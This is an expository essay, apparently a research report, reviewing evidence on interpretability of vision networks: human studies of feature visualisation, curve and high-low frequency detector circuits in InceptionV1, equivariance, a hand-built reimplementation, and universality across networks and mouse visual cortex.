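In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict a neuron's activations from example images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activates it. They were right 82% of the time with generated images as examples and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered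 faster and more confidently with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

These percentages may be too high as a measure of understanding. A participant can sometimes find the right answer by elimination, because one of the new photographs resembles the images that activate the neuron least. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a second network. They didn't run this control on InceptionV1, but Borowski and colleagues had also tried showing a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, which removes this shortcut. Accuracy fell but was still higher with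 photographs (about 73%) than with generated images (about 65%).

If feature visualisation shows what causes a neuron to fire, it should help people predict what happens when part of an image is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron, each with a square patch covering a different place, and chose the copy that would activate the neuron more. They were right 68% of the time with images generated by feature visualisation, 66 to 67% with photographs or other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. The generated images helped a little, but there was no sign that they convey causes better than photographs do, which had been the main argument for using them.

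Weak firings are the main difficulty for the claim of purity, and they are also the ones people interpret worst. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine vision networks and found none easier to interpret than InceptionV1. They then made the task harder for two of the others, ResNet-50 and a version trained on captioned images, by asking participants to judge photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with generated images it fell close to chance. If InceptionV1 is similar, people can learn very little about a neuron's ordinary activity from pictures of what excites it most.

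*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It proves that knowing where a function is largest and smallest generally isn't enough to predict its values anywhere else. For example, $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x^{10}$ both rise from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, so a perfect feature visualisation would be the same for both. But at $x=0.9$, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is about 0.35. The proof limits what a maximum can guarantee, but real neurons may be more predictable than the worst case.

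Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether InceptionV1 processes generated images the way it processes photographs. They used images generated for neurons in the final layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared activations in every earlier layer. For roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a generated image of a class were about as similar to those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of a different class were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test doesn't cover visualisations of neurons in mixed3b, a layer with only a few layers beneath it, so it isn't direct evidence against the images of curves.

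In a further experiment, they modified InceptionV1 so that its final-layer neurons had misleading visualisations, while its accuracy on photographs barely changed. This is a problem for anyone who uses feature visualisation to audit a network that someone else built, but nobody tampered with the curve detectors. They advise using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, always combining it with other methods such as dataset examples, and confirming those hypotheses in other ways.

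Newer methods produce more recognisable pictures. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write in *VITAL* that existing methods often produce repetitive patterns that people can't identify, especially for recent networks. Their method adjusts an image until the activations it produces have similar statistics to those produced by real photographs. For a neuron inside the network, they take those statistics from image patches that strongly activate it. This probably makes the image easier to read, but it also makes the image less independent of the dataset examples, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence of what the neuron responds to.

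### What survives of the curve result

The evidence for three of the four claims would be strong even without feature visualisation. The team drew a curve, rotated it and saw the activation rise or fall. Because they changed only the curve, the drawings are more direct evidence of causality than the generated images are. The drawings also support generality, although small changes can have large effects. Rotated photographs and drawings both support the claim that the neurons form a family, apart from the gaps.

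Purity, the claim that the neurons respond only to curves, depends much more on the disputed methods. Three findings support it: feature visualisation never turned up a second kind of image, attribution pictures showed curves in patches labelled as unrelated, and one person's labels for one neuron fit the hypothesis reasonably well. The first two rely on generated images, and the third leaves 45% of the activation unexplained. A second function that produces strong activations seems very unlikely, since the generated images and the photographs that activate the neurons most consistently show curves, but one that produces weak activations remains possible. The weights in the circuit might show whether anything other than a curve can excite the neurons.

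Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the series in his Alignment Newsletter, was impressed by how many separate methods the team applied to the same neurons. He wrote that the first three sources of evidence were often enough to convince him, and that the team would then present three more. He was a sympathetic reader, but the number of methods does matter, because later experiments would have cast serious doubt on the curve result if it had rested on feature visualisation alone.

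### A first glance and several months

The team expected to understand this family of neurons in a week. They spent months on it, and thought a complete investigation would fill a book. But they also wrote that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that this is usually possible for other families too. OpenAI's Microscope shows a neuron's feature visualisation and dataset examples in a few seconds, and the team considered the two together strong evidence of what a neuron does.

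Researchers reached two levels of understanding of these neurons at different times. The first is knowing what a neuron mainly responds to, and the second is knowing how it responds across the whole range of its activations and to carefully varied stimuli. In 2013, before InceptionV1 existed, researchers had published figures hinting at curve detectors in another network. Olah recognised the family in InceptionV1 in mid-2018, just under four years after the model's paper. The detailed account came out in June 2020, 5.7 years after the model's paper.

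The difference in effort is much larger. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel count roughly 7,000 neurons in InceptionV1, fewer than Distill's figure of around 10,000. At one minute per neuron, a person could glance at all 7,000 in about 117 hours, or roughly three weeks of work. If the "months" spent on the ten curve detectors were three, studying the whole network at that pace would take 175 years. That is certainly too high as a forecast, because the team spent part of those months inventing methods that they could reuse, and several people could work in parallel. Still, detailed study at anything like this pace could cover only a small part of the network.

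Most of the other neurons will probably get only a brief look, based on feature visualisation and dataset examples and usually not checked with drawn stimuli, rotation tests or hand labels. The results of Borowski, Zimmermann, Geirhos and their colleagues are therefore more worrying for the brief descriptions of thousands of neurons than for the detailed account of these ten.

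## How the network's weights build a curve detector

The drawings and rotated photographs show what excites the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, but not how the network computes the response. In *Curve Circuits*, Olah and Cammarata followed the connections from the curve detectors back to the pixels, through all five of the network's early layers. They found that the network assembles small edges into lines, lines into small curves, and lines and small curves into larger curves. At each step, the large positive weights are where the pieces of the larger shape should be.

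### From edges to curves

Many neurons in the first layer, conv2d0, are Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes in one orientation, and it responds to edges that run along the stripes. The two-by-two filter used earlier to explain convolution is a very crude version of one.

A single Gabor filter responds only if the correct side of the edge is dark. But these filters almost always come in pairs, in which one has the other's weights with the signs reversed. If we leave out the bias, a patch of image that gives the first filter a value of $x$ gives the second $-x$. The next layer, conv2d1, can add the two after their ReLUs:

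$$
\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|.
$$

The sum is large for an edge in the right orientation, whichever side is dark. Neurons in conv2d1 also combine filters with slightly different orientations, but this layer is a 1×1 convolution, so it can't combine edges at neighbouring positions.

The third layer, conv2d2, is a 3×3 convolution, so it can combine neighbouring edges. Several horizontal edges side by side make a horizontal line, and if the outer edges tilt downwards they make a tiny curve. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 detect lines. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) also describe neurons in this layer that prefer several nested curves with increasing radii, which they believe help later curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii.

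In mixed3a, the network combines these pieces into better line detectors and early curve detectors. The early curve detectors still have weak responses to curves that face the opposite way, responses the team calls echoes. The ten neurons in mixed3b take most of their input from these line and early curve detectors, and they have no echoes.

### Tangents and opposite curves

The tangent to a curve at a point is the straight line that touches the curve there and runs in the same direction. At the top of an arch the tangent is horizontal, and it gets steeper further down each side. A short stretch of a large curve looks like a line along the tangent, or like a small curve that bends slightly away from it.

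To detect a large arch, a neuron needs positive weights from neurons that detect horizontal lines at the top of its window and sloping lines at the sides. It also needs positive weights from neurons that detect small arches at every point along the large one. Olah and colleagues found this pattern in InceptionV1. The 5×5 grid of weights between an early curve detector and a mixed3b neuron with the same orientation contains a curve of positive weights, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative.

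We can work through a simplified case with made-up numbers. Suppose a neuron in mixed3b detects large arches and has only two inputs from mixed3a, one that detects small arches and one that detects small bowls (arches turned upside down). The grids of weights are

$$
W_{\text{arch}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1&-1&-1&0\\-1&2&3&2&-1\\2&-1&-1&-1&2\\-1&0&0&0&-1\\0&0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}
\qquad
W_{\text{bowl}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&-2&-3&-2&0\\-2&0&0&0&-2\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}
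$$

and the bias is −5. Each input neuron outputs 4 wherever its own kind of curve passes, and 1, its echo, wherever the opposite kind passes.

The first example is a large arch that passes through the five positions with positive weights in $W_{\text{arch}}$. Those weights add up to 11, so the small-arch neuron contributes 4 × 11 = 44. The small-bowl neuron's echo contributes 1 × (−11) = −11.

If a large bowl replaces the arch and touches the same place, it passes through the three middle positions of the second row, then turns up into the top corners. The small-arch neuron contributes only its echo, 1 × 7 = 7, while the small-bowl neuron contributes 4 × (−7) = −28. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a texture with small arches at all 25 positions.

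| Picture | From small arches | From small bowls | Bias | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve (arch) | 44 | −11 | −5 | 28 | 28 |
| Opposed curve (bowl) | 7 | −28 | −5 | −26 | 0 |
| Texture of small arches | 4 | −11 | −5 | −12 | 0 |

The arch and the bowl run in the same direction where they touch, so a horizontal line detector would respond to both. But they bend in opposite directions, and the negative weights make use of this. Without $W_{\text{bowl}}$, the bowl would produce 7 − 5 = 2, and the mixed3b neuron would have an echo of its own. Inhibition from opposite curves is probably at least part of why the real mixed3b neurons don't have echoes.

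In the real network, early curve detectors with the opposite orientation do inhibit the mixed3b neuron at every point along the curve. If an early detector's orientation is close to the mixed3b neuron's but not identical, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two line up better.

### Two convolutions shown as one

The 5×5 grids that the team reads are the multiplied-out weights described earlier. In the curve detectors' branch of mixed3b, a 1×1 convolution reduces mixed3a's 256 channels to 32 before the 5×5 convolution. Write $r_{m,c}$ for the 1×1 weight from channel $c$ of mixed3a to intermediate channel $m$, and $s_{k,m}(u,v)$ for the 5×5 weights from there to neuron $k$. The combined weights are then

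$$
w_{k,c}(u,v)=\sum_{m=1}^{32}s_{k,m}(u,v)\,r_{m,c}.
$$

This gives each curve detector 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 weights, each connecting two neurons that a researcher can look at. The intermediate channels would be harder to interpret because each mixes many neurons from mixed3a.

Ignoring the ReLU makes no difference if all 32 intermediate values are positive, but otherwise the result can be wrong. For example, suppose an intermediate channel subtracts neuron Q from neuron P, and the curve detector multiplies the channel's output by 2. The combined weights are +2 for P and −2 for Q. If P is 5 and Q is 3, the combined weights and the network both give 4. If P is 3 and Q is 5, the combined weights give −4, but the ReLU turns the intermediate value of −2 into 0, so the network gives 0. Q can cancel P's contribution through this channel but can't reduce the curve detector's input any further, and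 the weight diagram doesn't show this limit.

Limited inhibition might also explain combing, the neurons' preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve. A curve detector has to distinguish one strong line from a texture of parallel lines. It seems to do this partly through weak inhibition from lines that run alongside the curve. *Curve Detectors* suggests that the network may also get this effect indirectly. Edge detectors in conv2d1 fire less when there are lines perpendicular to them. So if a curve detector takes a little positive input from edges that cross the curve, lines parallel to the curve will reduce that input, but never below zero. The preference for perpendicular lines would be a side effect of that positive input.

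### One explanation for ten neurons

The ten detectors have roughly the same arrangement of weights, but rotated, so the team did not need a separate explanation for each one.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this pattern equivariance. They borrow the term from mathematics, where a function $f$ is equivariant if

$$
f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)
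$$

for every transformation $g$ in some set. In other words, transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output in a corresponding way. Here $x$ is an image, $g$ rotates it by a multiple of 36 degrees around one position, and $f(x)$ lists the activations of the ten curve detectors at that position. Rotating the image by one step moves every activation one place along the list:

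$$
(a_1,a_2,\dots,a_{10})\;\longrightarrow\;(a_{10},a_1,\dots,a_9).
$$

This holds only approximately in InceptionV1, since the ten neurons are not evenly spaced.

The weights have the same symmetry. The grid that connects two neurons depends mainly on the angle between their orientations. If we rotate both orientations by the same amount, the grid rotates with them. For example, turning $W_{\text{arch}}$ by 90 degrees gives the weights from small sideways curves to a detector of large sideways curves.

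Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced at 90-degree intervals. A grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one, which makes 16 grids and 400 weights in total. These are hard to understand as a table of numbers, but the two detectors in a pair can be related in only four ways: the same orientation, the opposite orientation, or a quarter turn in either direction. Someone who understands one grid of each kind can work out the other 12 by rotating them. The team chose these detectors because their weights were clean and their spacing was even, so other pairs are probably messier.

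Equivariance greatly shortened the explanation of the whole circuit. In his summary of the series, Rohin Shah estimated that it reduced the amount to understand by about 50 times, but he didn't show how he got this number. Ten rotated copies would give a factor of ten, and the lines and early curves that feed the curve detectors also come in rotated versions, which may account for the rest. Olah and colleagues compare this to reading a computer program that repeats the same function in many places. A reader who notices the repetition needs to understand the function only once.

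Convolution similarly reduces the work of studying the network, because it applies the same detector at every position by design. Training produced the rotated copies without a built-in rule, along with other kinds of copies. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect the same thing at different sizes or in different colours, and mirror-image pairs are common in the middle layers.

To test whether they were imposing this pattern on the network, the team trained a new one, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The layer corresponding to mixed3b learned curve detectors, along with versions of several other InceptionV1 families. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. It is only modest evidence, because the design guaranteed the rotations, though it did not guarantee that curve detectors would be among the rotated features. The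 network was also very inaccurate, since the team had not tried to tune it.

Equivariance has limits as a shortcut. Researchers still have to find the families, which can mean looking through many neurons. A family can also have missing members. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the curve family but are not apparent from individual neurons. One member may also have slightly different connections from the rest, and someone who studied a single member and rotated the result would miss the difference.

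### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

People can easily persuade themselves that they see a pattern in thousands of weights, so the team tested their explanation by using it to build curve detectors. They set the weights of an empty network by hand and measured how the resulting neurons responded to curves. According to Shah, the person who set the weights did so without looking at those in the original network.

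In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, Olah calls the hand-set network a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for rewriting a program from an understanding of what it does, without copying its code. The network has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a Python program filled in the weights. The program could be small presumably because a few rules, applied at different angles, generate most of the weights.

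The team then showed the same drawn curves to the hand-set neurons and to the originals. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-set neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues had already written in *Zoom In* that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. Both papers describe a broad resemblance, and the match is not exact.

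Unlike the original neurons, the hand-set copies are not robust to changes in colour or texture. Through the layers of InceptionV1, shape detectors gradually take in more input from colour and texture neurons. For example, a horizontal line detector receives positive input from neurons that detect a difference in colour between the areas above and below the line, and negative input if the colour changes from left to right. This helps it find lines that differ in colour from their surroundings. The team could describe such connections, but the hand-set network reproduces only the part of the algorithm that deals with shape.

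### What the reconstruction proves

The reconstruction shows that the algorithm the team described is sufficient to detect curves in the drawings they tested. A vague or mistaken account of the circuit would probably not have produced working detectors, because someone who sets weights by hand has to choose the size and sign of every connection.

However, the reconstruction doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because two networks can respond similarly to drawn curves and compute those responses differently. The evidence for that comes from InceptionV1's own weights, which are positive along the tangent and negative for opposite curves. Later layers also use the curve detectors as we'd expect, to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The reconstruction adds evidence that a pattern like the one in the weights can detect curves, and the two kinds of evidence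 are much stronger together than either is alone.

Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the circuit to suggest that the curve detector fires for anything besides curves, but they also said they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. This matters because Cammarata's hand labels had not fully settled whether the detector fires only for curves.

Small weights can matter if there are enough of them. Suppose 6,000 of a neuron's 6,400 weights have a size of only 0.05, half positive and half negative, and each multiplies an activation of 1. Their contributions would cancel out. But a picture that activated only the inputs with positive weights would add 3,000 × 0.05 = 150, several times the 28 that the matching curve produced in the example above. These numbers are also made up, and a real photograph is unlikely to produce such an extreme imbalance, but much smaller ones could still explain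 some of the weak firings.

Comparing responses to drawn curves can't settle this, because the drawings contain little else. A more direct test is to delete the small weights from the original network and see how the neuron's responses to photographs change. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) takes a related approach, removing weights while trying to preserve a chosen feature. It credits the Distill group's diagrams with giving a strong visual intuition for how simple features combine into complex ones. To test whether later layers depend on anything the reconstruction leaves out, one could replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-set ones and count how many more photographs the network misclassifies.

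### Fifty thousand parameters

Shah estimates that the curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, roughly 1% of InceptionV1. People could understand that many parameters well enough to reimplement them from scratch, which he considered a good validation of the method. But if equivariance reduces the work by a factor of 50, the team only had to understand the equivalent of about 1,000 independent parameters.

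He also cautioned that the curve circuit is still far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters. A model with one billion parameters has 20,000 times as many as the circuit. How much harder it would be to explain depends partly on how often its parts repeat. Rotated copies are useful in vision because a curve can appear at any angle, but text has no obvious counterpart to rotation. Shah wondered whether equivariance is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or specific to vision, and what it would look like in language.

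## High-low frequency detectors, and whether findings recur in other networks

Most people would expect a vision system to have curve detectors, and biologists had already found similar cells in animals. But while cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1, the Distill group also found fifteen neurons in mixed3a that they had not expected. Each responds to fine texture on one side of its window and smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network builds these neurons and what it uses them for.

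Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. If a pattern repeats every $\lambda$ pixels, its frequency is $1/\lambda$. Here are two rows of pixels from a grey picture:

$$
\text{fine: }\;0\;5\;0\;5\;0\;5\;0\;5
\qquad\qquad
\text{coarse: }\;0\;0\;0\;0\;5\;5\;5\;5
$$

If both patterns continue, the first repeats every two pixels and the second every eight, so their frequencies are 1/2 and 1/8. Both have an average brightness of 2.5, so a neuron that only compared the average brightness of neighbouring areas would miss the border between them, but one that compared frequencies would find it.

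### What the fifteen neurons respond to

The team began with the methods they had used on curves. Feature visualisation produced images with a fine pattern on one side and a smoother one on the other, and the contrast remained when they generated a deliberately varied set of images. The photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons, 3a:136, often showed a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neuron also fired where the brushed metal of an MP3 player met its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark, so it responds to a change in frequency whether or not an object ends there.

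They also drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle, so they form an equivariant family like the curve detectors.

There is less published evidence about high-low frequency detectors than about curve detectors. Olah and colleagues wrote that all seven of their arguments about curve detectors could be adapted to these neurons, but the 2021 article doesn't include a hand-labelled sample of weak firings or a copy of the circuit with weights set by hand. We therefore know less about whether high-low frequency detectors have a weak second function.

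### How the previous layer builds them

The network could build an oriented detector in at least two ways. It could combine smaller detectors that already have an orientation, as it does for curves, or it could combine two kinds of neuron with no particular orientation, with one kind on each side of the window.

The weights show that it mostly does the second. Most of the strong weights from conv2d2 to 3a:110 come from two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to smooth ones. One group excites 3a:110 from the left side of its window and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups feed all the high-low frequency detectors, in different spatial arrangements.

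To check that the groups were real, the team used a form of non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the weights from every channel $c$ of conv2d2 to every detector $k$ with two shared lists of numbers and two grids per detector:

$$
w_{k,c}(u,v)\approx h_c\,H_k(u,v)+l_c\,L_k(u,v),\qquad h_c,\,l_c\ge 0.
$$

Here $h_c$ and $l_c$ are channel $c$'s shares in the first and second groups. The grids $H_k$ and $L_k$ show where each group excites or inhibits the detector. Only the grids can contain negative values.

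A factorisation into two groups always returns two, so getting two was not evidence of anything. The team tested what each group responded to by drawing plain textures at different frequencies and angles. The angle made little difference to either group, but one responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones.

The two grids for each detector were also close to exact opposites. If $L_k=-H_k$, the detector adds up the difference between fine and smooth texture at each position, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. For a simplified detector with only two positions, left and right, and made-up activations of 4 or 0, the results are:

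| Picture | Fine-texture group (left, right) | Smooth-texture group (left, right) | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 − 0 − 0 + 4 = 8 | 8 |
| Smooth left, fine right | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 0 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −8 | 0 |
| Fine everywhere | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Smooth everywhere | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0 − 0 − 4 + 4 = 0 | 0 |

This explanation leaves out some details. Neuron 181 of conv2d2 already detects contrasts between textures. If the network used it for that purpose, its weights to 3a:70 should form a positive stripe down the middle of the window, but they resemble those of the other fine-texture neurons, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. The fine-texture group also responds a little to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear in the feature visualisations.

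### How the next layer uses them

In mixed3b, the high-low frequency detectors mainly help find the boundaries of objects. In a photograph with a blurred background, texture often changes abruptly where an object ends. Neuron 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries, combines this clue with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

A boundary detector doesn't need to distinguish which side has the finer texture, and neuron 3b:345 gets strong positive input both from detectors with fine texture on the left and from those with fine texture on the right. In the simplified example, adding the output of a second detector with the opposite signs would give 8 for each of the first two pictures and 0 for the others. The network does the same with pairs of opposite edge filters in conv2d1.

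A neuron that detects an object can also use negative weights from a high-low frequency detector at places where the object should continue without a break.

Schubert and colleagues call boundary detection by far the main use of high-low frequency detectors. They ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the overall size of the weights connecting them to these detectors, and eight of the top 20 help to detect boundaries. That is less than half, so "the largest single use" might be more accurate. The others include detectors of bumps, line-like and curve-like shapes, and textures. The team inferred these roles from weights and did not report deleting the high-low frequency detectors to see how much worse the boundary neurons became.

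### Why an unexpected feature is a harder test

The high-low frequency detectors are evidence that the Distill group could find features it didn't already have in mind. This matters because a sceptic could say that the group found curve detectors because it was looking for them, and that its methods would miss anything people wouldn't think of. The high-low frequency detectors confused the team at first and only later seemed simple, so the team couldn't have been reading an idea it already had into the pictures.

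But this shows only that researchers can understand some unexpected features, not how many. The group wrote an article about a family they managed to explain, and neurons that remained confusing were much less likely to get an article. Once the team had the idea of a frequency contrast, they could also have been too quick to see it everywhere, so the drawn textures and the weights are better evidence here than the first impression.

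An unexpected feature is also useful for testing the claim of universality. Edge detectors in two networks are not very surprising, but if an odd feature that nobody designed appears in both, coincidence is a less likely explanation.

### The same neurons in other networks

Olah and colleagues showed examples of both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from three other networks: AlexNet (the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest), VGG19 (a plain stack of convolutions from 2014) and ResNetV2-50 (a version of the 2015 winner's design). They had also seen a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they hadn't put enough work into comparing networks to give confident answers.

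They also described what better evidence would look like. Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but such neurons may detect different things. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would be correlated, for example, because dogs have fur. A proper test would first establish what several features are, then show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To extend the claim to circuits, researchers would need to find matching features across several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

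The 2021 article partly does this for one family. It shows individual high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In each network, the family's orientations cover the full circle. The team then factorised the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and again found one group for fine texture and one for smooth texture, with nearly opposite grids. InceptionV1 compresses its channels through a 1×1 convolution just before this step, which could have produced such tidy groups by itself, but the same groups appeared in networks without that bottleneck.

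This is fairly good evidence that one small circuit recurs. It is weaker evidence for universality in general, because all of the networks are convolutional and trained to classify photographs, and two are direct successors of InceptionV1. In AlexNet trained on Places, the team found only "candidate" detectors, in three orientations. Both families are also in roughly the first third of the network, where features depend least on the classes it is trained to distinguish. InceptionV1's dozens of dog detectors would probably be much less useful in a network trained on scenes.

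### Branches and bands

Two later articles in the Circuits thread looked for patterns in how networks arrange their neurons and weights. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examined layers designed with parallel branches and found that related neurons tend to gather in the same branch. For example, the curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer are in the 5×5 branch.

The larger filters in that branch may suit curves better, so this grouping could follow from the design. AlexNet is a cleaner case because its two early branches have the same design. Its designers split the early layers so that the network would fit on two graphics processors. One branch learned mostly black-and-white edge filters and the other mostly colour detectors. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had already reported in their 2012 paper on AlexNet that this happened in every training run, whatever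 the random starting weights, although which branch learned colour varied.

In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found a pattern that recurs in some networks but not others. In the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, many grids of weights form horizontal bands, varying with height but hardly at all from left to right. AlexNet does not have these bands. The team suspected that networks learn them to preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard. When they trained a network on photographs rotated by 90 degrees, the bands rotated too.

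If the explanation is right, banding depends on the design of the network's final layers, so someone who knows the design can predict whether banding will appear. That would save work on a new model, but only for researchers who know why the pattern appeared in the old one.

### A similar response in mouse visual cortex

Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if artificial networks predicted a previously unknown feature that biologists then found in a brain. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

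Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They showed 5,100 photographs from ImageNet to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision. They then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response and used it to generate images, much as in feature visualisation. For each neuron, they made 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at 85% of the maximum or higher. The next day, they showed such images to the same mice. On average, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, so the predictions were reasonably accurate.

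Many of the neurons had a window with two parts. One part responded to a fixed pattern in a fixed place, and the other responded to any piece of a certain texture. In about three quarters of a random sample of neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part did. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that both help to find boundaries. In AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026), Andreas Tolias, one of the senior researchers, likewise describes differences in texture and frequency as the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background.

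The mouse neurons differ from InceptionV1's detectors in that half of the mouse neuron's window requires a particular pattern, while both sides of the InceptionV1 detector respond to generic texture. The evidence about boundaries is also less direct than the evidence about the two-part windows, because the researchers tested boundaries on their model of the neurons and not on the mice. In one test, they replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with stripes, and 99.1% of the modelled neurons responded most to a picture that included a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the modelled neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

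The study looked for changes to an image that a neuron ignores. It was also not designed to test the prediction from 2020, and the team made the comparison with artificial networks only afterwards. In a way this makes the resemblance more convincing, since they were not searching for high-low frequency detectors. But a loose match noticed afterwards is weaker evidence than a precise prediction that comes true, and artificial networks have many known features that a new kind of cell might resemble. I think the resemblance is moderate evidence that this kind of feature is useful to vision systems in general.

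### Whether newer networks are easier to read

Even if features recur, a new network whose neurons are harder to interpret could take more work to understand. The most direct evidence is a 2023 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found none of its nine networks easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers tested about 84 neurons from each network and kept 76,000 answers that passed their quality checks.

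With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet varied far more, from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were no easier to interpret. With generated images as examples, the more accurate networks were somewhat harder to interpret.

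InceptionV1 may have had an advantage in the comparison with generated images, because researchers had developed the method mainly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the method's usual settings didn't work well on other networks, so they wrote a procedure to choose two of the most important settings for each neuron. They also took InceptionV1's neurons only from the ends of its modules, but sampled other kinds of layer in other networks.

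Small differences in these scores don't mean much. Colin and colleagues found in a control experiment that people can partly solve the task by elimination, and that this helps more for some networks than for others. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and a vision transformer 80%. The order reversed when these scores were compared with a baseline, which was how well people did with almost uninformative examples. The transformer was 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 was 23 points above. Nobody has published such a baseline for InceptionV1 in that study, so its exact place in the ranking is uncertain.

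Colin and colleagues then changed the task. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, and asked people to click where a feature would fire in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the same size class, trained in other ways, scored between 71 and 80. Again, better performance on other tasks didn't predict better scores. This suggests that greater capability won't by itself make models legible. The result doesn't show whether InceptionV1 is easier to read than these transformers, because it wasn't among the six models.

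Human tests are also expensive. Testing all of InceptionV1's neurons this way would cost around $25,000, by the 2023 estimate. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic score that correlates well with people's answers, and Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* applies it to every neuron in 835 models. The score can't settle the question of universality, because it measures how easily someone could recognise what excites a neuron, not whether two networks have the same neurons.

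### How much work a second model would take

Universality matters for lag because it determines how much of the work researchers have to repeat. Suppose explaining a network from scratch takes $C$ weeks, and confirming that it has only features and circuits already known from another network takes $c$ weeks. If a share $r$ of the work concerns things that recur, the second network takes

$$
(1-r)\,C+r\,c
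$$

weeks. With made-up values of 100 weeks for $C$ and 5 for $c$, the second network takes 14.5 weeks if 90% recurs and 90.5 weeks if 10% does. In the first case, the original network bears most of the cost and later lags could be much shorter. In the second, each model starts almost from the beginning, and a new release every year would leave researchers permanently behind.

Olah and colleagues asked whether we would seriously study any species besides humans and a few domestic animals if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. By analogy, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of visual features if networks share them, but would focus on a handful of socially important models if they don't. The group also allowed for intermediate cases, where "some lessons transfer between models but others need to be learned from scratch".

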